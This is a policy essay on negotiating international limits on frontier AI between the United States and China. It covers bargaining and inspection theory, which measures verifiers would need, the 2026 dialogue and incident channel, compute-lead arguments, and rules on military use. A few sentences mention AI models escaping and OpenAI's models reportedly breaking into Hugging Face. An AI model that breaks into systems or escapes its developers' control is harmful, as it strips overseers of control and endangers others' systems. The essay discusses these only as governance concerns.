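James Fearon, a political scientist, separated two problems in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). States have to agree on terms, and then make each other keep them. When they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement is easier, because a state that cheats loses many years of benefits. But bargaining is harder, because better terms also bring benefits for many years, so each side holds out longer for them. The underlying trade-off between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best terms goes back to Schelling, according to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*.

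Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units a year to two parties together, and each wants a 6 to 4 split in its own favor. The treaty will end in twenty years, whenever they sign it. A party that accepts the smaller share now gets 80 units. If it holds out for *w* years and then gets the larger share, it receives 6 × (20 − *w*), which is more than 80 if *w* is less than six years and eight months. If the treaty will end in one year instead, *w* must be less than four months. In both cases, a party gains by holding out if it gets the larger share before a third of the time has passed.

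A limit that the parties revise every year is easier to sign, since nobody commits to bad terms for twenty years. But they have the same argument each year, and if each round takes four months, twenty rounds take six years and eight months. Each round also sets a precedent, so negotiators may fight over a one-year number as though it would last much longer.

A revision can also change which side benefits from the limit. Suppose a new technique works best for developers with many chips. The side with more chips will want to relax a compute ceiling at the next review, and the other side will look for safety reasons to keep it. If the old number stays in force during the talks, whichever side prefers it can stall. The follower in the example could stall for months because it is still below the ceiling. A formula that changes the number by default removes this advantage, but the parties then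 bargain harder over the formula.

### What inspectors would have to see

Coe and Vaynman blame most failures of arms control on inspection. A deal has to be transparent enough for each side to catch the other cheating. It also has to be secure, meaning that inspections don't reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections of the 1990s because its government believed that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, whose construction spies could follow without inspections, but failed to limit armies.

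In their model, a state weighs the gain from arming in secret against the chance of getting caught. If one ignores discounting and the cost of the attempt, the deal holds when the other side detects a secret effort in any given period with a probability of at least

τ = λ(G / S − 1) / (1 − λ).

Here λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period, G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being punished, and S is the total value the deal creates for both sides. If G is four times S, the inspectors need a 16% chance of detection when λ is 5%, 33% when λ is 10%, and 75% when λ is 20%.

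Better training methods raise λ, because a cheat needs fewer chips and finishes sooner. They also make a secret run easier to hide. Inspections that were good enough at signing can therefore become too weak even if the ceiling falls on schedule. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, since a few hidden weapons matter less when each side has a hundred. By the same reasoning, a ceiling far below the frontier, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, needs closer inspection than one near it.

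Changing the yardstick changes what inspectors have to see.

| Yardstick | What inspectors need | What else they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number and type of chips, and how long they ran | Where a state's chips are and how it got them |
| Pretraining loss | The pretrained model, its training code and its data | The methods behind a developer's lead |
| Capability index | The finished model, with permission to train it further | The strengths and weaknesses of a model that the rival's army may use |
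| Share of compute spent on research | Logs of every job, and some transcripts | The company's research plans and its customers' business |

If negotiators replaced an outdated compute ceiling with a ceiling on loss, inspectors who used to count chips would have to read source code. The leader has more to lose from showing its methods, while a follower under export controls may have more to lose from showing its chips. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre, for example, would see which banned chips had reached it, and their government could then close the route they came by. So rivals who disagreed about which measure to use would partly be disagreeing about whose secrets to expose.

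Rivals find it harder to agree on limits for a technology that also has civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is built into both the armed forces and the economy. AI poses a problem on both counts, because one data centre may run the same model for a hospital and an army.

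### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments last held official talks on AI in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, calls the gap of more than two years remarkable and argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume talks. China's foreign ministry said the two leading AI powers need to work together on developing and governing the technology, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

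Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the dialogue and the channel for incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes an official American statement announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and an official Chinese one announcing an "AI Dialogue". The two governments published different names for the same talks, so they would need a good deal of care to publish the same definition of training compute.

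*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

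The two governments could define a reportable incident by its effects, such as a model from one country breaking into computers in the other. That definition would not need revising as models improved. An expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China warns that each side could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and a hotline can prevent that kind of misunderstanding. But a government that reports an escape also reveals to its rival what its models can do and how badly it guards them, so it may stay silent about the worst cases.

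*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the Chinese account of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen, reports that Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a foreign ministry spokesman says in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global rules that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A body with the power to move a limit would need members and voting rules, and the two governments start with opposite views of who should be on it.

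China and the United States also seem to want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated AI talks, much like earlier climate talks, as one way to steady the whole relationship, while American officials focused on national security and managing risk. The expert in AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing and joint exercises. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent has said the dialogue will include sharing testing methods. That could eventually give inspectors on both sides a test they trust, which any ceiling on capability would need.

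### Whether a lead in chips makes a limit affordable

Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". His company, Anthropic, argues in a post on two scenarios for 2028 that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States tightens its export controls and keeps its advantage in compute. The reasoning is that a state will accept a limit only if it expects to do worse without one, so the United States should give up its advantage only as part of a deal, if at all.

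This leverage may not last. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200s it is allowed to buy because it is building its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A government that expects its position to improve has a reason to put off signing. The controls also sour the talks. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts list the new American curbs on chips among the things that could test the US-China truce.

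In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research group Forethought, Parrack argues that the United States can slow down safely because of its advantage in AI compute. Parrack puts total US AI compute at about nine times China's, while RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good, with research speed growing roughly with the square root of compute.

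On these figures, an American laboratory could match its Chinese counterpart's research with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that haste can itself cause delays, as failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their models from theft. Without that protection, the American lead could disappear overnight. And if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched only that amount, the United States would still have 17 times as much compute as China left for running models.

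The essay considers three objections: China might pool its compute while American companies could not, export controls might fail while the United States was going slowly, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first is serious. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that, whatever the national totals, China needs only enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs, and that it may already have them. CSIS also expects matching those runs to get harder, since a frontier run may need millions of chips by 2030.

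By a rough calculation, a cap adopted only by American companies would erode their lead much faster if China pooled its compute. If they cut research from 66% of their compute to 15% while Chinese companies stay at 66%, an American laboratory's research compute falls from 3.5 times its Chinese counterpart's to 0.8 times. Its research then runs at about 0.9 times the speed, and a four-month lead lasts about three years. If China instead pools all its compute in one laboratory, while American compute is split equally among five companies, each American company's research compute falls from 1.8 times the Chinese laboratory's to 0.4 times. Its research runs at 0.64 times the speed, and the four-month lead lasts about eleven months. Both estimates are too long, because they leave out what the follower can copy.

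If export controls failed and each American laboratory's advantage halved, each laboratory would need 57% of its compute to match its counterpart. So Parrack's argument supports a moderate slowdown by one side much better than a severe one.

The American lead in chips also gives China a reason to refuse a joint limit. If a treaty capped model capability, both sides would reach the cap and then compete on how many copies they could run, as Huntington's theory implies. The United States could run nine times as many as China. China might respond by asking for a limit on chips, but the United States would then be giving up the advantage that let it accept the cap.

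### Rules on use

A rule on how AI is used avoids much of this bargaining. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That rule means the same thing whether a computer advising a president runs a model from 2024 or 2030. Following it doesn't require the leading state to give up its lead or the other to accept second place. Both states also have a reason to follow it without inspections, since neither wants a software fault to start a nuclear war.

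That last reason is good but not conclusive. A government that feared a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead, though by most accounts it kept a few officers in the launch process.

The military agreement from Shenzhen extends the idea beyond nuclear weapons, so it is vaguer. In one sentence, AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying it covers "any military decisions that SI makes" and then only "major military actions". The Chinese account of the meeting that Xiong edited includes Xi's general call for human control but no mention of a military rule.

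A requirement for human involvement can also weaken as models improve, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose an officer has to approve each target that a model proposes. In an eight-hour shift, the officer has 48 minutes for each of ten proposals but only 29 seconds for each of a thousand, and at that pace will probably approve nearly everything. More accurate models make this worse, because people stop checking advice that is almost always right. The parties could add a minimum time per approval or a maximum number of approvals per officer, but they would then have to revise that number as models improve.

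Rules on use also cover only what a government decides to do. They would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face, because nobody had decided to use the models for that. They also do not bind an amateur with a downloaded model, or slow a company that uses its current AI to build the next one. States could agree on further rules of this kind, such as a ban on AI attacks against hospitals or nuclear command systems. But where the danger comes from the model itself, or from anyone who can get hold of it, they would still need a limit on what developers build.

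### Who should set the limits

Most of the numbers under discussion in late 2026 come from the companies the limits would constrain. Karpf objects to this in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic, because the government would require rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He also expects the company to revise its proposals if they get in its way. He cites Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold the industry liable for the harm it causes.

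Karpf's more practical point is that pay could compromise the evaluators who would work inside the companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the companies' own backers pay outside evaluators as much, the evaluators depend on those backers. If the evaluators earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its accounting fraud.

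The companies' choice of measures gives this objection mixed support. OpenAI proposed pretraining loss, on which Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit unless someone corrected for differences in tokenisers. But Anthropic prefers a capability index on which its own best model is ahead, so it would be the first to reach a limit set on that index. Both companies have also published measurements that no regulator had. A government that set a limit without such figures would be guessing, as American officials were with supercomputers.

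Companies could not set a limit between rival states anyway, because American developers can't bind Chinese ones. Governments would have to set it, and could require companies to supply the measurements. They could also deal with Karpf's point about pay fairly cheaply, since a hundred evaluators on $400,000 each would cost $40 million a year, less than a single large training run.
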